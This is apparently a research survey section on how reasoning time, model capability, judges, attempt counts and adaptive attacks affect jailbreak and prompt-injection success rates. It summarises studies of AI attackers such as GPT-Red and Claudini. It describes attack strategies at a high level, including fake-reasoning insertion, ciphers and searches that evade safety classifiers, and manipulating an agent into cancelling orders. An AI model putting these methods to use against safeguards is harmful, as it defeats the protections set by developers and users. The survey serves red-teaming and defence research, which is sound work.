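Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated some of OpenAI's tests using 12 downloadable reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a thinking budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They made the model answer when it reached the limit and prompted it to continue thinking if it stopped early.

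More thinking helped against prompt injection in tests where the prompt explicitly told the models to ignore planted instructions. Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of these instructions with the smallest thinking budget and about 75% with the largest. More thinking made almost no difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

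The two large competitions found smaller effects. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust in 2025, and extra reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini, whose attack success rate was slightly higher at high reasoning effort.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) also reran saved attacks from the indirect prompt injection competition on two versions of Kimi K2. The attacks worked 30% of the time on the version that thinks before it answers and 35% on the one that doesn't. With more than 2,400 attacks, a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. It may understate the benefit of thinking, because some of the saved attacks had originally succeeded against the thinking version and none against the other. However, Moonshot released the two as separate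 models, so differences in training could also have contributed.

Thinking was off for most of the other models in that competition. The exceptions included Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest model to break, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the hardest. Haiku was less robust than the larger Claude models, which ran with thinking off, so thinking time can't explain how the Claude models ranked against each other.

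### Thinking versions that were easier to jailbreak

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found a large effect in the opposite direction. They sent 520 harmful requests to several models, both plain and with each of six well-known jailbreaks. Two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B, had versions with and without thinking. The table gives the percentage of replies that an automated judge considered safe.

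| Model | Plain requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 99.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 97.3% | 52.0% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B, no thinking | 99.8% | 84.3% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B, thinking | 75.0% | 42.1% |

The result for Qwen3-8B was similar with the HarmBench requests, where thinking lowered the safe rate under jailbreaks from 64.3% to 41.9%.

The two studies tested different conditions, so this result does not necessarily contradict the flat one that Wu and colleagues reported for the same model. Wu and colleagues used harmful requests without added jailbreaks. On such requests, Wang and colleagues also found only a small difference for Qwen3-8B, and the large drop appeared only with jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues also compared short thinking with long thinking, whereas Wang and colleagues compared thinking with none. Switching thinking on could weaken a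 model's refusals even if longer thinking does not weaken them further.

The conflict with OpenAI's results is harder to resolve. OpenAI tested its models on a version of StrongREJECT with 35 known jailbreaks and 60 harmful requests, scoring each model on its worst 10% of replies to each request. The models did better almost every time they thought for longer, possibly because OpenAI had taught its reasoning models its safety policies, while the smaller models had less safety guidance to use when they reasoned. Wang and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. When they briefly instructed the model to be a safe assistant and refuse harmful requests, the thinking version of Qwen3-8B improved from 52.0% to 90.8%. The version without thinking also improved, to 98.8%, so the gap narrowed but did not close.

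### Why reasoning can help either side

According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model must do three things to respond safely to an attack. It must tell apart the different parts of its input, such as the user's instructions and the contents of a web page. It must know a rule for what to do, and it must apply that rule to a case unlike those it saw in training. They argue that longer thinking helps with this last step. A model that answers immediately may react to superficial features of a request, but one that reasons can recall the rule, work out what the request would lead to and compare the two.

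This explains why thinking helped most when the prompt contained a clear rule, such as an instruction to ignore certain text. When the rule is vague or the model has learned it badly, more reasoning only gives the model more time to apply it, and may even lead the model to justify an exception.

Reasoning also adds text that an attacker can influence. If a jailbreak leads the model to write that a request is probably fictional or authorised, it then has a reason to comply. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that every step of reasoning is another chance for the model to be persuaded.

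In both competitions, some attackers inserted text that looked like the model's own reasoning, in which it had already decided that the harmful action was acceptable. This had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. Since most of the models had thinking switched off, it isn't clear whether models that think are more or less vulnerable to it. The prefilling tests on GPT-OSS 120B support both possibilities, since the model's reasoning usually led it back to a refusal, but not when the prefilled opening had been designed for that model.

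The reasoning can also be harmful, even if the final answer is a refusal. Wu and colleagues note that this risk grows with each token, much as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If each token of reasoning had a 0.01% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one did would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When they judged only the reasoning, longer thinking did make the models look much less safe. One model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept planted instructions out of its reasoning about 90% of the time with the smallest thinking budget and less than 20% with the largest.

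Much of this is harmless, because a model may have to mention a planted instruction to decide to ignore it. It matters more when the user can read reasoning that contains a secret or the details of a dangerous procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide the reasoning, but Wu and colleagues note that users sometimes extract it anyway. Hiding it also doesn't help with agents that use tools while they reason, because they can take a harmful action before they reach a final answer.

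## Attack success as a function of the gap between attacker and target

Most studies of model size and thinking time vary only the target model. Panfilov and colleagues also varied the attacker in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, and found that attack success closely follows the capability gap between them. This is the strongest evidence that general capability matters for jailbreak resistance.

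### More than 600 pairs of models

In the study, language models tried to jailbreak other language models. The tests covered over 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 different targets. The attackers used four kinds of attack in which a model writes the prompts, much as a human red-teamer would.

Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and only the best attempt counted. The researchers used a shared system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), so differences in those instructions can't explain the results. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

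More capable models were better attackers, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between an attacker's capability and its success. They were also harder to break. When the researchers left out four early Llama models, the target's capability accounted for 83% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.83), which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.91. The correlation in the two large competitions was about −0.31.

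Scores in the social sciences predicted attacking skill better than scores in the other MMLU-Pro subjects. This makes sense if jailbreaking is mostly persuasion. But a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others, so the result doesn't prove that knowledge of psychology is what makes a good attacker.

### The formula

Panfilov and colleagues summarise the results with a formula based on the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

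logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 on MMLU-Pro adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 0.85 to 0.90 adds 0.46, because the second step removes a third of the remaining errors. The capability gap is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the predicted attack success rate (ASR) comes from

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The formula describes how success against a given target changes with the attacker. The parameter k is how strongly success depends on the capability gap between the two, and b sets the success rate when they are equally capable. The median values are 1.73 for k and −0.79 for b.

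If the two models have equal scores, the gap is 0 and logit(ASR) is −0.79, which gives a success rate of about 31%. If the attacker scores 0.62 and the target 0.85, their logits are 0.490 and 1.735, so the gap is −1.245. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives a logit(ASR) of −2.94, or a success rate of about 5%.

The table applies the median values to other pairs.

| Attacker's score | Success against a target at 0.62 | Success against a target at 0.85 |
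|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.62 | 31% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 57% | 13% |
| 0.85 | 80% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 50% |

Small predicted rates are hard to check with this design, since 5% of 50 requests is only two or three. The rates also apply to 25 attempts, and an attacker who makes more could succeed more often.

The evidence about attackers is cleaner than the evidence about targets. When many attackers try to break the same target, its safety training can't explain why some do better. But targets differ in their safety training, and the formula has no separate term for that, so anything that makes a target easier or harder to break than expected from its score has to be included in k or b.

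### The forecast for human red-teamers

A person's general ability changes little from one year to the next, while models keep improving, so in the formula a human red-teamer is an attacker with a fixed score facing targets whose scores rise. An attacker with a score of 0.62 would succeed 31% of the time against a target at 0.62, 14% against one at 0.75, 5% against one at 0.85 and 0.6% against one at 0.95. Panfilov and colleagues therefore expect human red-teaming to become much less effective as models become more capable than the people testing them. If human testers then failed to jailbreak a model, their failure would no longer show that the model was safe from a more capable attacker.

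Human attackers still succeeded against every model in Gray Swan's November 2026 competition. Success rates against the best-protected models have fallen over the years, as the forecast predicts, but developers also worked hard on their safeguards during that time.

An exam score also describes a human attacker poorly. A person can spend weeks on one model, remember what worked, and copy published methods. The attackers in the 600-pair study had at most 25 attempts per request and no such history. If people learn faster than developers fix vulnerabilities, their success rate could stay level or rise while their general ability stays the same.

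Human attackers also use software. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 participants, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Some of that difference may come from who chose to automate and on which tasks. Still, a person who directs a capable model isn't limited to their own ability, and that model can improve every few months.

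### Models that do not fit the curve

Panfilov and colleagues excluded four Llama models that were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, most plausibly because of their safety training. These models are a problem for any claim that capability decides the outcome. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to describe the trend among the other 25 models, but the R² of 0.83 then describes how well capability predicts robustness without the clearest exceptions.

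The formula can represent such a model with a lower b. In a hypothetical case where safety training lowered b from −0.79 to −3, an equally capable attacker would succeed about 5% of the time. A target with the median values would have to raise its own score from 0.62 to 0.85 to get the same protection against an attacker at 0.62. Safety training could in principle add as much robustness as a very large gain in capability.

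MMLU-Pro is also a weak proxy for a target's defences, because its questions don't require a model to recognise manipulation or refuse anything. As in the newer tests with old jailbreak templates, a higher score may partly reflect that a model is newer and has had more safety training. Comparing 29 finished models can't separate the effect of that training from any direct effect of capability.

The formula also becomes more sensitive to small score differences near the top of the test. If the attacker scores 0.90 and the target 0.88, it predicts a success rate of 39%. With the scores swapped, it predicts 24%. A difference of two percentage points could easily come from a few badly written questions, so MMLU-Pro scores are of little use for predicting contests between the leading models.

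### Reasoning models as attackers

Rising capability can make existing models less safe, even if it makes new ones harder to jailbreak. In the formula, the attack success rate against a target that stays at 0.62 rises from 31% to 80% as the best available attacker improves from 0.62 to 0.85. This matters most for downloadable models, since developers can't patch the copies that people already have.

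Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, use the term "alignment regression" for the possibility that each new generation of reasoning models could undermine the safeguards of earlier ones. They gave four reasoning models a written instruction to jailbreak nine widely used models, then let the attackers plan and hold the conversations themselves. In each ten-turn conversation, the attacker pursued one of 70 harmful requests. Three language models rated the replies for harm from 0 to 5, and only the top score counted as a success.

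The headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) for which at least one attacker got a top-rated answer from at least one target. Each request was tried with 36 pairings of attacker and target, so it could count as a success even if most attacks on it failed. Even in cybercrime, the easiest category, only 7.89% of the targets' replies received the top score.

The rates for individual attackers and targets, which also count requests with at least one success, are more informative:

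| Attacker | Requests broken on any target | Target | Requests broken by any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | o4-mini | 34% |
| | | Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| | | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

The conversations contributed to the attacks' success. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the same requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave answers with the highest harm rating to only about 4% of them.

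This study only partly supports the idea that attacking skill grows with capability. Qwen3 235B, a large reasoning model, did badly as an attacker because it often revealed its plan to the target or confused its role with the target's. Those are failures of a particular skill that a general exam score could easily miss. The targets' resistance also tracked capability poorly. Llama 3.1 70B resisted much better than GPT-4o, and Claude 4 Sonnet resisted far better than any other target.

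The attackers relied mainly on flattery and on giving the request an innocent purpose, which agrees with the finding that social-science scores predict attacking skill. However, their instructions had already suggested most of these strategies, and the models added few of their own. The experiment shows that a model can carry out a known strategy without supervision, at low cost and for a user with no expertise, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning models invent new strategies.

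Newer models appear to be more inventive attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compares several recent models as prompt-injection attackers, including Gemini 4 Argon and models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Gemini 4 Argon was better than weaker attackers at rewording an attack so that the target didn't treat it as suspicious. The paper also compares the attackers' results with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and suggests that skill at prompt injection correlates with skill in other areas of computer security. If that holds up, a hacking test might predict an attacker's success better than an academic exam does. However, the paper compares only a handful of models and studies prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

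### Training a model to attack

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not cover special training for the attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes attackers trained by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, and its results give an idea of how large that omission is. The best attacker, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with only 14 billion parameters, succeeded 90% to 91% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 82% to 93% of the time across the three targets in a further test.

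With the median values, the formula predicts a 90% success rate only if the attacker is far more capable than the target. Against a target that scored 0.80, for example, the attacker would have to score about 0.96. A 14-billion-parameter model from 2024 scores far below that. The comparison is rough because the tests counted attempts differently, but the discrepancy is big enough that training almost certainly made up for a large deficit in general capability.

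Removing an attacker model's refusals was not enough to make it effective, because it still had to learn how to attack. Several models that had lost their safety training but had no practice at attacking did poorly.

OpenAI has done the same on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against a varied group of defending models while those models learned to resist it. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent flagship models. It covered both jailbreaks and prompt injections, though most of the published results concern injections.

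Wallace and colleagues compared models with human red-teamers by reusing scenarios from the indirect prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, with no special training and allowed to submit only one untested attack, did about as well as the human participants. It did better when it could try its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. This bears directly on the forecast, because it shows that by mid-2026 models had caught up with human red-teamers in at least this setting. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

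Because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, comparing the two roughly shows what the extra training added. On ten tasks that involved stealing simulated data from a coding agent, they made similar progress at first. GPT-5.5 then got stuck on the harder tasks, while GPT-Red continued to find attacks. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

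A capable attacker can also help the defender. OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios then fell below 4%. The drop probably happened because GPT-5.6 had trained on this attacker's work, although the gap formula also predicts a steep drop for a more capable target. In tests with attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

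An outside test suggests the protection may also depend on the attacker. OpenAI found steady improvement with each generation, whereas the Anthropic benchmark results described earlier showed hardly any between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI measured success per attempt and Anthropic measured it within 15 attempts.

### Automated discovery of attack methods

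In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote programs that search for attacks, rather than writing the attacks directly like the attacking models discussed so far. Until recently, human researchers did this work. An agent received more than 30 earlier methods and their results. It then proposed a new method, tested it and studied the outcome, and could repeat this for 100 rounds with little or no human help.

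The best earlier method got 48% of 40 harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a downloadable OpenAI model that developers can use as a safeguard classifier. Two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced methods that succeeded on 75% and 80%. An agent's method also succeeded in all 50 tests against a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, although the agent had developed it on smaller, unrelated models. The best earlier method succeeded in 82% of tests against that model.

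The agents made most of this progress by combining and adjusting known ideas. They rarely came up with new ones, and they did much worse when they started with only one earlier method. Still, the result suggests that an attacker's strength depends on more than its own skill at persuasion. A capable agent can draw on years of published research and improve on it in a few days, and the program it writes will work for someone who understands none of it.

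General capability again predicted the results only loosely. The two best agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, while GPT-5.5 made less progress than Opus 4.6 from the same starting point. Kimi's success matters for misuse risk because anyone can download the model and no developer can ban them for running it.

These methods need access to the target's weights, so an attacker can't apply them directly to a model available only through its developer's service. They are a more immediate threat to downloadable models and to products that rely on a downloadable classifier. Developers can run the same search on their own safeguards before release, and *Claudini* argues that this should be the minimum test for any new defence.

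## Why the studies report different correlations

Panfilov and colleagues found that a target's capability accounted for 83% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.83), while the figure for Gray Swan's two competitions was about 10%. Both results can be right. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, which depends on the mix of harmful requests, the attacker's resources and the definition of success. Studies that differ on these points estimate different probabilities. A correlation also depends on which models the researchers include.

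### Small samples

The injection competition covered only 13 models, and Dziemian and colleagues report a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success. A correlation can't go beyond −1 or +1, which makes its sampling error lopsided. Fisher's transformation corrects for this:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On the z scale, the error is roughly symmetrical, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here z is −0.32 and the standard error is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to 0.30. This corresponds to correlations from −0.74 to 0.29.

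The competition results fit a strong relation, in which capability accounts for about half of the variation, but they also fit a mild relation in the opposite direction. Researchers would need about 80 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.31.

But chance is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. The same calculation for the 25 models behind the R² of 0.83 gives an interval of −0.96 to −0.81, which doesn't overlap the competition's. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because models from one developer resemble each other and so provide less information than unrelated models.

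In a small sample, chance can push a correlation up or down. One measure in Wang and colleagues' study of agent-safety tests was how often a model correctly judged harmless behaviour to be harmless. As they added models, this measure's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20. Its correlation with safety on AgentHarm was −0.64 for seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 for 18. When the researchers drew seven of those 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

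### The range of capability

Panfilov and colleagues attacked models ranging from Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to OpenAI's o3. The competition's models were mostly large and recent. A wide range of capability raises the correlation because the differences in capability are large compared with everything else that affects the result.

A standard formula estimates the size of this effect, assuming a straight-line relation with the same scatter throughout:

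r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full set of models, r′ is the correlation in a narrower set, and u is the standard deviation of capability in the narrower set divided by that in the full set. The table starts from r = 0.91, ignoring the sign.

| Spread in capability | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Half | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| A quarter | 0.48 | 0.23 |
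| A seventh | 0.30 | 0.09 |

A narrower range of capability could by itself lower the correlation from 0.83 to 0.1 only if the competition's models had about a seventh of the spread of the other study's models. They were probably more varied than that, since they included Amazon's Nova 1 Premier as well as Claude Opus 4.5. The wide range is more relevant to how robustness changes over several generations of models, and the narrow range to choosing between current flagships.

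### Pooling different developers

Suppose three developers each release three models. Each cell in this invented example gives a model's capability score, followed by its attack success rate.

| Developer | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 30% | 50, 20% | 60, 10% |
| B | 50, 40% | 60, 30% | 70, 20% |
| C | 60, 50% | 70, 40% | 80, 30% |

The correlation between capability and attack success is −1 within each developer's models but 0 across all nine, because the developers with more capable models have weaker safeguards. At a capability score of 60, the attack success rate is 10% for A, 30% for B and 50% for C.

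Pooling can also create a correlation. If developer C had the strongest safeguards and A the weakest, attack success would fall with capability across the nine models even if it were flat within each family. One remedy is to subtract each developer's average from its models' scores and success rates before calculating the correlation. In the original example, this gives the within-family correlation of −1.

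Panfilov and colleagues used a shared system prompt and left out four unusually robust Llama models. Both choices reduced the differences between developers and so probably raised the R². But the trend extended beyond single model families. A curve fitted only to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models closely matched the results for reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. The curve for Llama 3 was different, because attackers needed a larger capability advantage to succeed as often against it as against the Qwen2.5 models.

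### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The R² of 0.83 was measured on jailbreaks, and the correlation of −0.31 on prompt injections. A model can resist one much better than the other. Among 18 models Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89, but the second-worst on InjecAgent, a prompt-injection test, at 0.32. GPT-4.1 nano had the best score on InjecAgent, 0.94, but scored only 0.42 on AgentHarm. It isn't clear whether testing prompt injections instead of jailbreaks raises or lowers the correlation.

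Llama 3.1 8B's high AgentHarm score may also come mostly from failed attempts at harmful tasks, which AgentHarm counts as safe, rather than from refusals.

### Weak models that count as safe

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out that a model gives useful harmful help only if it is both willing and able. They had tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. The answers turned out to be mostly vague or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, scores each reply as

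(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 or 0 and the other two are ratings between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a completely useless answer.

Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests given to a model without safety training, which would have answered without a jailbreak, and to harmless MMLU questions given to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to reduce answer quality the most.

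*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss by making models refuse harmless subjects such as maths, where jailbroken answers can be checked. Jailbreaking reduced accuracy by as much as 92%.

Jailbreaks now reduce accuracy much less in the most capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it thought for as long as possible. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, some of which Haiku couldn't decode, so a different selection might have given a smaller gap between the two models.

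Scoring whether jailbroken answers are useful, and not only whether the model refuses, pushes the correlation towards capable models being easier to break. Suppose a jailbreak overcomes refusals 60% of the time on a weaker model and 45% of the time on a stronger one, and that 67% of the weaker model's jailbroken answers are useful, compared with 92% of the stronger model's. The attacker then gets useful help 40% of the time from the weaker model and 41% of the time from the stronger one, so the stronger model's better resistance is not visible in the score.

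This may explain a result in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), where the models that produced better travel plans, articles and code also had higher attack success rates. Usefulness is still the right measure for someone estimating the harm a jailbroken model could do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures willingness and ability separately, then multiplies them. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, safeguards made a bigger difference to this combined measure in larger models, because those models had more dangerous ability to hold back.

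### Judges

A judge can also bias the correlation in the opposite direction. Nguyen and colleagues had three small models answer harmful requests translated into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Guarani. The attack success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers reviewed 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

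Keyword matching counts a model's confused reply as a successful attack, so it exaggerates the vulnerability of less capable models and makes capability look more protective than it is. Two researchers who score the same replies by different methods could therefore report correlations with opposite signs.

The stricter judge sometimes gave a higher success rate. For an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story, the success rate was 37.3% under the judge using StrongREJECT's criteria and 0% under a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences.

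Human labels give some idea of which judges to trust. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overestimated harm by an average of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for both StrongREJECT and the HarmBench judge that Panfilov and colleagues used. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) later had two automated judges rate the same replies. One flagged 4.4% as unsafe, and the other, a HarmBench judge, flagged 0.3%. Human reviewers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

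A judge's mistakes matter much more when each request is tried many times. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a model that never gives harmful help will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. Nguyen and colleagues sent plain requests 100 times each. Keyword matching counted all of the requests as broken, the stricter judge counted half, and a rough manual review put the figure at 42%.

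### Attempts and best-of-N sampling

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the number and arrangement of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna, a small chat model. At first, the science-fiction attack had one attempt per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When the science-fiction attack had five attempts and the rewriting attack had a single search of five rounds, their success rates were 66% and 16%. Because the rewriting attack lost starting points as well as attempts, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of attempts.

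Best-of-N sampling makes the number of attempts the main variable. The attacker makes N random variations of one request, for example by altering the characters, and needs only one to work. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that success follows a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^−b

With invented values of a = 3 and b = 0.3, the attack success rate is 5% with one attempt, 22% with ten, 47% with 100 and 69% with 1,000. If a and b were fixed, a developer could estimate them from a small test and predict the success rate of a much larger attack. The paper makes this kind of prediction using a tenth of the samples.

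Biroli found that the exponent changes with the number of attempts. He tracked the share of requests still unbroken, which nearly equals −log(ASR) once most requests have been broken. The exponent for this share rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at between 100 and 1,000 attempts. A forecast that assumes a fixed exponent would therefore make a model look safer against a long attack than it is.

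The disagreement is about how many requests are almost impossible to break. Feng and colleagues' beta distribution gives an exact power law at large N. Biroli uses a log-normal distribution, which has fewer requests with extremely low success rates. He fitted both distributions to at most 100 attempts on two Qwen2.5 models and predicted the results for up to 10,000. The log-normal predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for the beta distribution. The test covered only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the variations were random noise added inside the model rather than changes to the text.

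Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually turns into a much faster, exponential fall. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once every request but the hardest has succeeded, the curve depends on that request alone. Its chance of failing on all N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is its chance of succeeding on a single attempt.

The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer, and therefore the correlation with capability. In Biroli's model, a wide spread of difficulty makes a language model easier to break with few attempts and harder to break with many. Panfilov and colleagues took the best result that any attacker achieved against each target within 25 attempts. The competition divided successes by all attempts, including participants' early experiments. Taking the best result probably gives a higher R², because it removes much of the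 variation caused by weak attackers and unlucky attempts.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Testing a defence with attackers who adapt to it can give a completely different result from testing it with a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The attackers repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results and kept what worked, using reinforcement learning, automated search, gradients or human creativity. Their success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

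| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 2% | 96% |

Filter models placed around the main model did little better. The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters the researchers tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth. However, it had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not have. Human attackers did better than the search, collectively breaking every scenario in a selection where it succeeded 69% of the time.

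Fixed attacks, such as old jailbreak templates, tend to make resistance appear to rise with capability, because newer models are both more capable and better prepared for these attacks. An attack can also be too weak to distinguish between models. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested four models with one family of attacks. The attack success rate was 48% for GPT-4o mini and 0% for the other three models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, so any correlation in these data depends entirely on GPT-4o mini.

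Very strong attacks cause the opposite problem. If they break every model nearly every time, success rates vary little between models, and the correlation with capability moves towards zero. Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned their attackers to stop refusing but didn't train them to write jailbreaks, so success rates could probably still differ widely between targets.

### Models and finished products

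The injection competition's organisers asked developers to switch off their safeguard classifiers, whereas FAR.AI tested complete services for its leaderboard. Including classifiers strengthens the correlation when the developers of the most capable models also have the best classifiers, and weakens it when a very capable model has poor ones.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often each jailbreak got past Anthropic's biology classifier and, in a separate test, how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Complicated ciphers evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that searches for text that misleads the classifier, evaded it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Most other jailbreaks almost never got through. These evasion rates come from only 25 harmful requests, but they show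 how much a product's score can depend on whether the test includes one particular attack.

### A design that separates capability from safeguards

To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary capability and safety training independently. They could pretrain models of four sizes on the same data, then give copies of each size no safety training, a standard amount or a large amount. They could analyse the results with

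logit(ASR) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂S + b₃CS

where C is capability and S is the amount of safety training. The coefficient b₁ gives the effect of capability without any safety training, and b₂ gives the effect of safety training when C is zero, which could stand for the average model. The last coefficient, b₃, shows whether the same training works better on more capable models, as Howe and colleagues suspect.

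Each combination would need several training runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models that followed the same recipe from different random starting points. The correlation in which jailbreaks worked was about 0.17 higher between closely related models than between models that shared only the recipe. Changing the safety data also changed how vulnerable the models were, which the researchers had not expected. Three runs for each of the 12 combinations would require 36 models.

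The researchers would then test every model with and without the same classifier, using a fixed set of attacks and adaptive attackers with equal budgets. They would record refusals separately from the usefulness of the answers, and report how often attacks succeed after different numbers of attempts.

Panfilov and colleagues considered giving all their target models the same safety training, but judged that this would be too expensive and that the resulting models would not represent the ones people use. They also note that developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use for safety training, so outsiders can't adjust for it. A cheaper option is to vary the thinking time of existing models. Dziemian and colleagues plan to do this in their next competition by testing models with thinking on and off.
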